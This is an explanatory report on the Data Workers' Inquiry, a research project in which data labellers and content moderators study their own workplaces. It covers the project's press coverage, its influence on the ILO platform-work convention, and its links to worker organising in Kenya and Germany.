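# The Data Workers' Inquiry: press coverage, academic reception and links to data-worker organising

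## What the Data Workers' Inquiry is and what it says it achieved

The Data Workers' Inquiry (the Inquiry) is a research project that pays people who label data and moderate content for AI and social media companies to investigate their own workplaces. The workers publish their findings on the project's website as reports, podcasts, comics, films and essays, some under pseudonyms. Three institutions run the project: the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru; the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin; and the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin). The first pieces came out in July 2024. New ones were still appearing in December 2026, when *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reported on one by Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile who films herself doing housework to train robots.

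### Data work and why its workers stay silent

Data work is the human labour of collecting, labelling, checking and moderating the data on which AI systems depend. For example, an image-recognition system can identify a cat because people have labelled the cats in many photographs. The Inquiry's *Our Methodology* also includes transcription, checking a model's output, and "AI impersonation", in which a person answers users while pretending to be the machine. Content moderation is also data work because a moderator who removes a post as hate speech produces a labelled example, which a company can use to train software that detects hate speech.

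Most of these people do not work directly for the company whose product they improve. Technology companies hire outsourcing firms, such as Sama in Nairobi or Telus Digital in Germany, or buy small tasks one at a time through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Milagros Miceli, the sociologist and computer scientist who leads the Inquiry, told Dachwitz in an interview for *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories* (2024) that hourly pay can be as low as 2 dollars in Kenya and 1.70 dollars in Argentina, and that nobody in the chain feels responsible for the worker when something goes wrong.

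The workers rarely say any of this in public, mainly because of non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to talk about the job. In *Data Workers' Inquiry*, an article for a blog of the German foundation FES, Miceli and Dinika describe a woman whose NDA barred her from discussing her work even with her psychotherapist. She told the therapist that she worked for a call centre, and the counselling did her little good. A court might not enforce such a clause, but Miceli told Dachwitz that some workers sought neither legal nor psychological help because they had heard that doing so would itself breach the agreement. Migrants also risk losing their residence permits, which may depend on the job.

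### Origin and funding

Miceli had studied data work for years before the Inquiry, among young people in the slums of Buenos Aires and among Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who labelled satellite images for drones. She published papers and won awards. Miceli writes in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* (2025) that she "built a career on those data workers' stories" while the workers' conditions stayed the same. She wanted a project in which the workers would do the research and could use it to organise.

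By mid-2023 Miceli had a rough idea and took it to Adio Dinika, then a doctoral student who had researched platform labour in sub-Saharan Africa, and he helped her turn it into a proposal. Camilla Salim Wagner and Laurenz Sachenbacher joined to run the daily operations, followed by Krystal Kauffman, a data worker and organiser. These five are the core of the organising team. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Workers' Inquiry* gives August 2023 as the starting date, which fits Miceli's account. The institute's *Spotlight* article says 2022, probably by mistake.

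Money was hard to find. Miceli wanted to pay the workers as researchers and to leave them free to name the companies they worked for, and she recalls funders who lost interest once they understood this. Gebru was the first to say yes. Miceli and Dinika name DAIR, the Weizenbaum Institute and TU Berlin as the funders. The fullest account of the method, by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, credits DAIR and the German Federal Ministry of Education and Research. The two lists may describe much the same money, if the ministry's share passed through the Berlin institutions. Neither includes a technology company. (Data Workers United, a network that DAIR and the Berlin organisation Superrr launched in late 2026, has a separate funder from the philanthropic network of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar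 and his wife Pam.)

### How an inquiry proceeds

The Data Workers' Inquiry is modelled on a questionnaire of 100 questions that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880. He believed that only they could fully describe their conditions and that answering would prepare them to act together. Later groups on the left developed this into a tradition called workers' inquiry. Miceli and colleagues combine it with participatory action research, in which the people affected by a problem help to study it and to change it. They call the result Workers' Inquiry as a Research Methodology (WIRM). Under WIRM, workers write the questions instead of answering someone else's, carry out the study and sign it, and the project calls them community researchers.

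The Inquiry first recruits participants, who must be data workers on a platform or at an outsourcing firm and must already take some part in organising. The second condition is partly for safety, since people backed by a union, a works council or an informal network can better handle an angry employer. It also means that participants are not a cross-section of data workers, and that their organising began before their research did. The organising team initially recruited through contacts from earlier studies; later, Miceli writes, workers heard of the project from one another and got in touch. Those who join go through the contract, the consent form and the risks with the team, in a language they read, and get help with invoices and tax papers.

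Each worker is paid €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours of work, usually over two to three months, for a total of €1,750 to €2,450. Miceli and colleagues chose the rate because it is about what an entry-level researcher at a German university earns and was the most they could afford. It is a very large sum in Nairobi, where Gebrekidan (2024), in *Content moderation*, puts the basic wage at Sama at $1.50 an hour. One hour of research therefore paid about as much as three eight-hour shifts of moderation. The project as a whole was still cheap. If all 25 first-phase workers stayed within the standard range, their fees totalled about €44,000 to €61,000. Each worker also managed a separate budget for paying interviewees, illustrators or a film crew.

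The second step is training and design. The workers attend group sessions on research methods and data management, choose a question, and then interview or survey their colleagues. Each has an adviser from the organising team, matched where possible by language and existing trust. Three moderators at Telus Digital started from Marx's own questionnaire and added questions about work-life balance and the standing of their occupation. Revisiting violent or degrading experiences distressed some of the workers doing the research again, a problem the team had not planned well for. Miceli brought in a trauma therapist only after the work was under way, and she writes that she should have done so earlier.

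In the third step, the worker turns the material into a finished piece, in a format of their choice. Most have chosen one that their colleagues would watch or read. The worker also decides how much to reveal, and can stay more anonymous by using a pseudonym, blurred images or a distorted voice. The Telus moderators named Telus and Meta in their podcast despite strict NDAs, so they used false names, had their voices altered, and spoke German because an accent in English might have identified them. Lawyers in the worker's country check each piece for legal risk before publication. Members of the organising team suggest edits and help with structure, and Miceli admits to daily doubts about how far to go.

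In the last stage, the pieces go onto the website under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. The licence is also meant to protect authors, because a journalist can quote a published piece instead of requesting another interview that might expose or upset its author. The team also holds public events and, where workers want it, supports campaigns that grow out of the research.

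### What the workers have produced

Published figures for the size of the project differ. The earliest is in the Inquiry's launch press release (2024), and DAIR's *Data Workers' Inquiry* gives two on one page. As of August 2026, the heading on the Inquiry's home page no longer matches the list below it.

| Date | Source | Data workers | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Launch press release | 15 | not given |
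| Undated | DAIR | 15 and 16 | not given |
| Undated | Miceli and Dinika | 17 | not given |
| May 2025 | Miceli | not given | 16, with eight more planned for 2025 |
| 2025 | Miceli and colleagues | 25 | 21 |
| August 2026 | Inquiry home page | 19 | 24 |

The counts differ mostly because they were made at different times. The project kept growing, and nobody updated the older web pages; DAIR's still has rows of Xs in place of the convenors' names. The number of workers also differs from the number of works, because three people made the Telus podcast together, while Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan has written two reports, the second on TikTok staff in London. The best figures for the first phase, 2023 to 2025, are 25 workers and 21 works. Opazo's report brought the total to at least 25 pieces by December 2026. The project grew a little more slowly than Miceli had hoped. Her plan implied 24 pieces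 by the end of 2025, but the 24 on the home page include at least one from 2026, Luciana's *This is Capitalism*, on Apple's outsourced data workers in Spain.

The pieces vary a good deal in form. Botlhokwa Ranta made a zine about migrant women at Sama, and Michael Geoffrey Asia wrote an essay about posing as an AI companion.

Gebrekidan's contribution is a written report of about 40 pages. She was a reporter in Ethiopia for five years, then moderated Facebook content for Sama in Nairobi from March 2021 until January 2023, when Meta ended its contract with Sama and 260 moderators lost their jobs. She interviewed more than 15 former colleagues, gave them all pseudonyms, and added her own observations. Her interviewees describe a target of 50 seconds for each post, eight hours a day of violent and sexual material, and 20-minute "wellness" breaks for which they had to ask in a group chat. Many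 distrusted the company's counsellors and thought they passed information to management. Several say they came to depend on alcohol, sedatives or antidepressants to get through the work and the nights after it.

A long case study covers the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, which began in November 2020. Sama hired its first eight speakers of Tigrinya, the region's language, in March 2021. (Gebrekidan calls this a year after the war began, but by her own dates it was four months.) Some of them watched footage of killings back home without knowing whether their families were alive, and Sama put them in the same team as Amharic speakers, some of whom supported the other side in the war. The report gives strong evidence of how the workplace ran, because people from different language teams describe the same rules and failures. It cannot show how common addiction or trauma was among Sama's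 moderators, because the interviewees volunteered, the diagnoses are mostly their own, and there is no comparison group. Writing the report was painful for Gebrekidan, but she also calls it therapeutic in her introduction.

In the short animated film *Life of a Latin American Data Worker*, Oskarina Veronica Fuentes Anaya tells her story. She is a Venezuelan living in Colombia who has worked on online platforms for more than ten years while managing a chronic illness and caring for relatives. She wrote the script in consultation with other workers in Facebook and WhatsApp groups, recorded the Spanish narration herself, and chose an animator she already knew. The group agreed that the most important problems to show were too little work, tasks that arrive without warning, and low pay. She says in the film that she needs between 35 minutes and an hour to earn one dollar, which works out at 1.00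 to 1.70 dollars an hour. To make enough she has to stay available all day, so she rests too little, falls ill, and then has medical bills to pay.

According to Miceli and colleagues, she and her peers decided not to name any platforms, but her own text beside the film names Appen as her main source of work. The decision may have covered only the film, or she may have changed her mind.

### The effects the project claims

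The organising team claims effects on public attention, policy, worker organising and research methods. Miceli and colleagues write that the pieces have circulated widely, that thousands of people watched the online events, and that the findings have directly informed policymakers. The Inquiry's *Papers and Reports* includes recommendations, drawn largely from the inquiries, on a draft International Labour Organization convention about platform work. Miceli's essay describes support for a works council at Telus, for the launch of the Data Labelers Association in Kenya, and for eleven women stranded in Nairobi who needed to get home. The team also presents WIRM as a method that other researchers can use, and offers its contracts and consent forms as free templates. Miceli wrote on May Day 2025 that the project "didn't fix data work or change the AI industry".

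## Who reported on it and which public bodies heard it

The workers who wrote for the Inquiry wanted public attention partly for their own safety. Most of the first authors used their real names and named their employers despite their NDAs, and Miceli told Dachwitz on launch day that they were relying on public pressure to protect them. Specialist media covered the launch. An essay from December 2025 received wider coverage, but journalists used it to make claims that went beyond what its author could know.

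### The launch and the TIME list

For his interview on netzpolitik.org, a German news site about digital rights, Dachwitz spoke only to Miceli. *Data Workers, In Their Own Voices* (Rand and Hendrix, 2024), a podcast episode for the non-profit Tech Policy Press later that month, features the workers themselves. Rand took her material from the Inquiry's online launch event.

One of the speakers, Mophat Okinyi, had labelled text for OpenAI in Nairobi to help train ChatGPT to avoid abusive language. Some of the text described the rape of children. He began to wake up screaming and could not bring himself to tell his wife why, and she left him. He says managers refused regular counselling because the daily targets left no time for it. He got one session, with a counsellor he thought unqualified, and when the team kept asking for more, the company sent them to work from home. Another speaker, Krystal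 Kauffman, described an Amazon Mechanical Turk task that required her to mark footpaths and tyre tracks on aerial photographs of a border. She stopped because she could not tell whether the client meant to help the people crossing or to detain them.

Okinyi's account fits what Gebrekidan's interviewees told her about counselling at Sama, but listeners heard it through the project's own event. He also argues that ChatGPT makes things up partly because frustrated workers labelled data badly. He saw bad labels himself when he checked other people's work. But his explanation is doubtful for the labelling project he worked on, since a wrong label on an abusive text would let abuse through and would be unlikely to teach a model false facts.

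In August 2025 TIME magazine put Miceli on its yearly list of the 100 most influential people in AI. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Milagros Miceli among TIME’s 100 Most Influential People in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), TIME's staff draw up the list from their own reporting and from recommendations by sources and industry leaders. Her place on it is therefore good evidence that people in the field had heard of her work, but it doesn't show that data workers were better off. TIME's editors praised her for the unease about her own awards that had led her to start the Inquiry.

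### Michael Geoffrey Asia's essay

Michael Geoffrey Asia trained in air cargo in Nairobi, found no work in aviation and took a job labelling data at Sama. The pay did not cover his family's needs, and colleagues told him about "chat moderation". Asia (2025), in *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, describes what this turned out to be. A company called New Media Services hired him as a "text chat operator" to hold romantic and sexual conversations with paying customers under invented names. (He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association.)

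He usually ran three to five personas at once, some male and some female. Several operators shared each persona across shifts, so he had to read back through the chat before continuing a stranger's story. He could not refuse or skip a conversation. The company paid $0.05 for each message that reached a minimum length, and it tested whether applicants could type 40 words a minute. To match Sama's basic wage of $1.50 an hour, he would have had to send a message every two minutes. His NDA stopped him from telling his wife, who believed he was repairing servers. Asia also interviewed seven colleagues, one of whom lost a partner and a two-year-old son over the job.

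Asia knew all of this first-hand, but the company never told him whom the customers thought they were writing to or what it did with the messages. He writes that he "always suspected" some customers took him for an AI companion, because they asked whether he was real. When he later read about AI companions, he concluded that the company was "probably" using his messages to train them, and wondered whether he had been impersonating one all along.

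His grounds for the suspicion are thin. The company recorded his messages, timed his replies and tagged each message with a code for its author, but any firm that pays by the message and monitors its staff would do the same. Customers who test whether they are talking to a bot are probably hoping for a person. The company also occasionally checked that its operators were human, which would make sense whether it was selling human attention or wanted human messages as training data. In his summary for the Inquiry's website, *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (2025), Asia describes the customers as people who "believe they're forming genuine connections". He most likely worked for an old-fashioned chat service with fake profiles, which may or may not have reused the conversations to train software.

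The essay also contains the stronger version. In the preface, Asia says without qualification that he "was tasked with impersonating and training AI companions", and his biography on the website repeats this. The organising team edited the essay and kept both versions, so journalists could use either.

Muldowney and Bender (2025) were the first to write about it, in *Report Reveals the Devastating Cost of AI Intimacy*, an issue of the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. They first say that Asia's work was "likely" used to train bots, but a few paragraphs later they write of him "having to appear as an automated partner", as if that were settled. The newsletter is also close to the project, because it advertises a book that Bender wrote with Alex Hanna of DAIR, who is an author of the Inquiry's report on platform work.

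Wilkins's article for the technology site Futurism, *AI “Companion Bots” Actually Run by Exploited Kenyans, Worker Claims*, at least attributes the story to a worker in its headline. But in the text he states as fact that customers confided in Asia "falsely believing they were talking to an unfeeling AI chatbot". The essay does not establish this, and Asia's own summary suggests the opposite. Wilkins worked from the essay, and neither he nor Muldowney and Bender report a reply from New Media Services. He was more careful with numbers, giving 154 to 435 million as an estimate of everyone who does gig work online. Miceli had told Dachwitz that this was the World Bank's figure for data workers alone, but the Bank was counting all online gig workers, so the number of data workers must be smaller.

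Koebler (2026) added his own reporting in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, published by the technology news site 404 Media in March 2026. He met Asia at a coworking space in Nairobi and learned that Asia had spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame before starting his evening of chats. Asia told him that he could no longer respond to his wife sexually. Koebler calls the chat work "the human labor behind AI sex bots" without mentioning Asia's doubts about this. The meeting makes the account of the harm more credible, because Koebler could question Asia and hear details that are not in the essay. It cannot settle what New Media Services did with the messages, since Asia does not know. Finding out would require company records or accounts from a former manager or some of the customers.

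By June 2026 Asia had appeared with the journalist Karen Hao on *Understood: Artificial Intimacy*, a podcast about relationships with chatbots. In the notes to the episode, *Behind the Bot* (2026), the producers present him as one of the workers who teach AI to "simulate intimacy" and ask how private such a relationship is. That question applies to Asia's customers only if they thought they were writing to software and did not expect a person to read their secrets. If they thought they were writing to Jessica, a student in California, the company deceived them with invented people, which is a consumer protection matter and has little to do with AI. The pay, the personas and the damage to Asia's marriage are the same in either case, but a campaigner who quotes the headlines to a regulator could be asked for proof that Asia does not have.

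### The European Parliament, November 2024

On 21 November 2024, Miceli, the sociologist Antonio Casilli and Leïla Chaibi, a French MEP from The Left group, brought data workers and organisers to the European Parliament in Brussels. The delegation came from Colombia, Italy, Spain, Syria and the United States, according to Télécom Paris' *(Un)Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Fuentes Anaya, who made the Inquiry's animated film, took part. *Gli accalappiapolli* (2025), an Italian blog's repost of an article from the news site Voxeurop, places her next to Dylan Baker, an engineer who had come mainly to tell politicians to listen to the workers.

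The Inquiry was only partly responsible for this. *AI Workers Go To Brussels* (Casilli, 2024) calls the event the outcome of EnCOre, a separate project that mapped data work in nine European countries. The two projects share several people, including Miceli. *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* (Miceli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) presented EnCOre's findings in April 2024, before the Inquiry had published anything. Chaibi's group, The Left, paid for that work, so it was already interested in the subject.

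Télécom Paris also calls the visit the first time a European institution had received such a delegation, which is true only in a narrow sense. According to the summary of *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?*, a panel of data workers had spoken in the same Parliament on 22 February 2024, at a forum where unions and campaigners pressed for the EU's Platform Workers Directive. A Telus moderator had testified in the German Bundestag the year before.

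The organisers' announced aim for November was to bring the workers together with the people who would regulate AI and to discuss how to improve the workers' conditions. Casilli and Télécom Paris wrote before the event, so their accounts are evidence only of the invitation.

### The convention on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. Its conventions bind the countries that ratify them. On 12 June 2026 its conference adopted Convention 193, on decent work in the platform economy, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The online magazine Bot Populi reported that the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it and that fourteen governments abstained, including those of India,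 Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. The American and Indian positions matter most for data workers, because many clients are in the United States and many workers are in India.

Writing for the Inquiry before the vote, Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues assessed the draft convention and made five recommendations in *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*. The table compares these recommendations with the adopted text, as quoted and explained by the labour lawyer De Stefano (2026) in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* and by Bot Populi.

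| Recommendation | Adopted text |
|---|---|
| Mention mental health and psychosocial risks explicitly | Article 4 covers accidents, diseases and "any other injuries" to health, without mentioning mental health |
| Limit NDAs that stop workers from talking about their work or organising | No such limit; under Article 24 states must protect platforms' commercially sensitive information |
| Count training, waiting and preparation as paid time | Article 10 protects pay that is already due under law or contract, without mentioning waiting time |
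| Widen human review of rejected tasks, including partly finished work and who owns it | Article 15 gives a review when an automated decision leaves a worker unpaid; nothing on partly finished work or ownership |
| Support work histories that workers can take from one platform to another | Article 16 gives a right to see, correct and erase personal data, but not to transfer it |

The right to a review is the closest match. If a platform's software rejects a finished task and withholds payment, the worker can ask for a review of the decision with "appropriate human involvement". But Article 15 expressly covers only decisions that an automated system generates, so it may not apply when a client on Mechanical Turk rejects the work by hand.

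There is also no reason to credit the Inquiry with the match. The March 2026 draft already had an article on explanations and review, so Salim Wagner and colleagues asked for a wider right, not a new one. De Stefano adds that spokespersons for the employers and the workers settled the final wording in private. There is little record of who argued for what, so the Inquiry's influence in private cannot be ruled out either.

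Mental health may be better protected in practice than the table indicates. De Stefano counts online content among the causes of occupational risk. He also reads Article 5, on the right to leave a dangerous situation, as allowing an online worker to stop looking at harmful material. A moderator's lawyer could use that argument, but it is one scholar's reading, and De Stefano discloses that he assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. The convention gives weaker support for portable work histories. The ILO's questions and answers, which eTrade for all republished, list the "promotion of decent work opportunities" among the convention's subjects, and a government might support such histories under that heading.

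A more basic limit is who counts as a platform worker. The convention includes the self-employed and online work, so it should cover someone like Fuentes Anaya. It less clearly covers a moderator employed by an outsourcing firm on an ordinary contract, as Gebrekidan was. Under Article 1, a platform organises work through automated decision-making systems and "upon request of the recipient or requestor". In May, three organisations warned in Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026) that this last phrase could exclude work that passes through subcontractors. They asked the ILO to delete it, but it is still there. De Stefano is more hopeful, because the convention also defines intermediaries in subcontracting chains and, where a state permits them, obliges that state to divide responsibilities between them and the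 platforms.

Other groups wanted much the same things as the Inquiry. The organisations behind the May comments asked for paid waiting time and did not get it. In Nairobi, during the conference, six workers' organisations demanded protection from psychosocial harm. They included the Data Labelers Association, for which Asia spoke, and the African Content Moderators Union. The Kenyan newspaper The Standard (2026) covered their press briefing without mentioning the Inquiry. Even if the negotiators had adopted all five recommendations, it would have been hard to tell whose pressure had influenced them.

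In 2025, Miceli and colleagues claimed that the findings had "directly informed policymakers", so the claim cannot rest on the ILO report, which came out the next year. The Brussels event gives it modest support, because at least one of the Inquiry's authors took part in a discussion at the Parliament, though under another project's name. The event does not show that any politician acted on what the workers said. The convention is a stricter test, because the Inquiry made specific written requests before the vote. Only the request about review has a clear counterpart in the convention's text.

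## What it contributed to organising in Kenya and Germany

A research project and a workers' organisation may involve the same people. The project may also document organising that is already under way, give it practical help such as money or legal advice, or cause something that would not otherwise have happened. Of these links, the Inquiry's organising team mostly claims practical help. But a reader who sees a union, an association and a works council on the Inquiry's website could easily assume that the project started them.

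Most of the organising in Kenya started too early for the Inquiry to have prompted it. Moderators in Nairobi first tried to form a union in 2019 and voted for one on 1 May 2023, three months before the Inquiry began. Ten Kenyan data labellers formed a collective at the end of 2023, about half a year before the Inquiry published anything.

### The African Content Moderators Union

Daniel Motaung came from South Africa to Nairobi in 2019 to work for Sama. The job turned out to be moderating graphic posts for Facebook. Sama had advertised such jobs under titles like "call centre agents", according to court filings summarised in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's case file *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. Motaung led an attempt to form a union, and the workers threatened to strike over pay and conditions. Sama fired him and told the others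 that they were expendable, and they gave up. The company says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing his colleagues.

The next attempt followed the mass dismissals of January 2023, when Meta ended its moderation contract with Sama. On Labour Day that year, about 200 moderators from Sama and Majorel, the firm that took over the Facebook work, met in Nairobi and voted to establish the African Content Moderators Union (ACMU). They covered 14 African languages, according to *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union*, a report in the Kenyan newspaper Nation. The foreign press also covered the moderators' campaign in October 2023, nine months before the Inquiry published its first pieces (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*).

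It is unclear whether the ACMU ever became a registered trade union. Nation reports the vote but no registration, and the founders of the Data Labelers Association later found it difficult to set up a union in Kenya. The ACMU was still active in June 2026, when it joined other groups in Nairobi in making demands about the platform convention, but this does not show that any employer had to bargain with it.

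The Inquiry's main contribution to organising in Kenya is the 2024 documentary *Data Workers Organizing*, in which Richard Mathenge records the conditions at Sama and how the ACMU came about. Mathenge, a co-founder of the union, had worked at Sama for two years as an annotator and team leader. He planned the film with the organising team, and Dinika travelled to Nairobi to help him interview three former colleagues. Mathenge had already spoken to Nation at the union's founding vote, so the project documented an organisation he had already helped to build. He hoped the film would inspire workers elsewhere to organise. It may have done so, but the founders of the Data Labelers Association name other influences.

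### The lawsuits against Meta and Sama

Motaung sued both companies in May 2022, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting. The dismissed moderators brought a second case in March 2023, arguing that their dismissals were unfair and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. Press reports and campaigners put the number of plaintiffs at 184 or 185, but the case title, Arendse and 182 others, indicates 183.

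Both cases depend on whether Meta is responsible for people whom Sama employed. Meta argues that it was never their employer and that a Kenyan court has no power over a company not registered in Kenya. Motaung's lawyers reply that the moderators worked inside Facebook's own systems, which also tracked their screen time. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes a series of early successes for the workers. In February 2023 a judge allowed Motaung's case against Meta to continue. In the moderators' case, the court found that Meta was their "true employer", and in June 2023 it ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide psychiatric care.

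The successes brought the moderators little. They said they never received the pay, and settlement talks under a former chief justice failed. DW's *Facebook parent Meta not in contempt* reports that the court declined to hold Meta in contempt in December 2023 because the judges thought the companies had believed they were acting lawfully. The Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in September 2024, which cleared both cases for trial. AllAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026) reports that a judge was due to rule on 12 February 2026 but postponed the ruling without setting a new date. The dispute over Meta's responsibility was still open in November 2026, when a Kenyan campaign group called for compensation (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

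By then Sama was closing. In April, *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (AP, 2026) had reported that Meta was ending another large contract, this time for work such as data labelling. In November, Perrigo revealed a letter telling creditors that the company was winding down (*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). Sama blames the lawsuits, though losing the Meta contract probably hurt it at least as much. With Sama in liquidation, Meta's liability matters more to the plaintiffs, since Sama may have little left to pay them. Meta's liability also matters to 30 other former moderators, who are suing the two companies for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

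The Inquiry had no visible part in the litigation. Nothias credits a Kenyan law firm, Nzili and Sumbi Advocates, and Foxglove, a British non-profit that takes on technology companies, and does not mention the project. The two are connected because Inquiry authors such as Gebrekidan lost their jobs in the same dismissals.

### Eleven women stranded in Nairobi

The end of the moderation contract was especially hard on migrants, many of whom lost their work permits with their jobs. Botlhokwa Ranta, a migrant who had moderated Facebook content at Sama, joined the Inquiry with three colleagues. They disagreed about what to study and ended up working separately. Ranta interviewed migrant women about sexual violence and about how far they depended on their visas, and turned the interviews into a zine, *The Unknown Women of Content Moderation*.

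While doing this research, Ranta learned that a group of dismissed workers, mostly migrant women, were stranded in Nairobi. Many had debts, unpaid rent and visas about to expire. She started to help them, and the organising team brought in other groups and raised money with the Berlin organisation Superrr. The money paid for new passports and plane tickets for eleven women.

Without the Inquiry, the eleven people very probably would not have got home, at least not then. Ranta found the women through her research, and the team had the contacts to raise the money. The evidence comes from the team alone, but Miceli and the later paper by Miceli and colleagues give the same number and the same account of how Ranta found the group. Neither includes the sum raised or the number of people who stayed behind. The help was emergency relief and left any claims the eleven had against Sama unresolved.

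### The works council in Essen

Three moderators who work for Telus Digital in Essen made the German podcast. Employees there have a works council, which the Inquiry's organising team calls a "workers' council". The team's two accounts of how the council began differ. In her May 2025 essay, Miceli writes that the team "stood by our co-researchers in Germany, when they founded a workers' council". According to the paper, published later that year, the moderators already had one when they joined the Inquiry.

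The paper is probably right about the order, though this can't be confirmed without the date of the council's election. It says plainly that the three were already organised through the council when they joined, which fits the project's rule about recruits. The two statements could both be true if Miceli knew and encouraged the moderators before they joined. Neither text says that the Inquiry started the council, and "stood by" could mean anything from legal advice to a friendly message.

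The later help is better documented. The team paid for a studio and a producer. The moderators' complaints and demands then became a letter to members of the European Parliament, which Miceli read aloud at a hearing. This helped people who could not safely appear under their own names.

The three moderators, all members of the large German service-sector union ver.di, also said in the podcast that the union had given them no legal protection. Miceli and colleagues do not explain what the moderators had asked for or how ver.di replied. If they wanted protection for a podcast that broke their NDAs, a union might well have hesitated. The organising team describes a "persistent lack of support from traditional trade unions in Germany" and mentions further efforts to deal with it.

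### The Data Labelers Association

Two leaders of the Data Labelers Association (DLA) tell different stories about how it began. Ephantus Kanyugi, its vice-president, labelled data in Nairobi for the outsourcing firm CloudFactory and then for Remotasks, an online platform. At first Remotasks paid him 10 to 20 dollars an hour; later he worked three hours for 2 dollars. *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, an interview by Arets for the WageIndicator Foundation, reports that Kanyugi saw this as a violation of his rights only after he met Berhan Taye, a researcher at Stanford University. At the end of 2023 he and nine others formed a collective. They wanted to set up a trade union but found this hard to do in Kenya, so they started an association in early 2025 instead.

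In *Organizing Across Borders*, an essay on the Inquiry's website, DLA president Joan Kinyua starts her account later, with a workshop in Nairobi in August 2024 where Kenyan data workers met moderators from Essen, Germany. The moderators said they had won breaks away from the screen and special glasses to reduce eye strain. Kinyua and her colleagues were "in awe" and decided that they first had to form a legally recognised organisation. In an interview with the AI Now Institute in early 2026, she put it more strongly: "We started our organization because of a German workers' council that came to Kenya".

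The accounts are consistent if the group already existed informally and the German visit led its members to make it official. Kinyua herself says that labellers had been talking about pay and recognition before the association took shape. SUPERRR Lab's workshop report, *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions*, lists members of the "Data Labelers Association" among the participants, months before the association launched.

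Superrr, not the Inquiry, organised the workshop, with Siasa Place, a Kenyan civil society group, and GIZ, the German government's development agency. The founders of the ACMU also attended. The participants demanded an end to NDAs that silence workers, direct employment by the technology companies, round-the-clock access to independent clinicians, and recognition of data work as an occupation. The Essen moderators had already taken up the last demand in their inquiry. They may well have brought the idea to Nairobi, though they could have held it long before the Inquiry.

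Kinyua's German supporters then put the group in touch with the organising team, whose members joined its regular online meetings. The DLA held its public launch on 13 February 2025. Taken together, the two leaders' accounts credit these people and organisations:

| Who | What they gave the DLA |
|---|---|
| Berhan Taye | Conversations that led the founders to see their treatment as a violation of their rights |
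| Siasa Place | Mentoring from early on, and access to meetings about tech workers |
| Mercy Mutemi, lead lawyer in the moderators' case | Teaching about labour and human rights |
| Essen works council | An example to follow, advice, and a recorded message for the launch |
| DAIR, Turkopticon and AI Now | Money for the launch |
| The Inquiry | Help with planning, invitations, flyers and a social media campaign, and the technical set-up for the online event |

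Turkopticon is an organisation of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and AI Now is an American research institute. Miceli writes that her team asked its "peer organizations" to support the DLA, so the Inquiry may also deserve some credit for the money. The sum was probably small, since Kanyugi told Arets a few months after the launch that the founders had so far paid for everything themselves. If others helped to fund the event, that was only roughly true.

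On this evidence, the Inquiry gave the DLA practical help but did not create it. The founders had been meeting since 2023 and, by Kinyua's account, had decided to formalise their group before they met the organising team. Without the team, the launch would probably have been smaller and fewer people abroad would have heard of it. In her essay, Kinyua gives the team more credit, calling it "integral to shaping the foundation and direction of the DLA". But she was writing on the Inquiry's own website, and in the AI Now interview she credits the German works council and does not mention the Inquiry.

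The project has since gone back to documenting. In *From Data Workers to Data Workers* (Aaliyah and Omar, 2026), two moderators from Telus interview Kinyua and Kanyugi about how they built the association. Asia is both the DLA's secretary general and an Inquiry author.

The DLA grew to 800 members within a few months, partly because its founders had trained thousands of labellers and still had their contact details. Most members keep their membership secret for fear of reprisals from the platforms. Koebler reports that the association signed up new members in February 2026 at one of its largest events so far, in the Nairobi Arboretum.

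The DLA has made less progress on improving conditions. In 2025 it was drafting a code of conduct for employers with Kenyan ministries and a human rights body, covering pay, sick leave and maternity leave. Kanyugi said that CloudFactory was willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses. These terms would be a substantial gain, since travel had once taken about 80 of the 180 dollars he earned there each month, but they are not yet in a signed agreement. The DLA also joined a campaign against a business law that it feared would expose workers to more exploitation. Kinyua told AI Now that a Business Laws (Amendment) Act had passed by early 2026. As she understands it, workers can now sue only the outsourcing firm and not the technology company behind it. If she is right, future workers in the position of Sama's moderators could have a claim only against a company in liquidation.

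Four months after the launch, Kinyua wrote that "visibility doesn't automatically translate to structural change", and that the founders had underestimated how much money and staff they would need once the event was over. The Inquiry is best equipped to provide publicity, and the DLA has already had a good deal of it. Kinyua still thinks publicity is useful. She told AI Now that "naming and shaming" companies works where the law does not, because they dislike bad publicity.

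### Data Workers United

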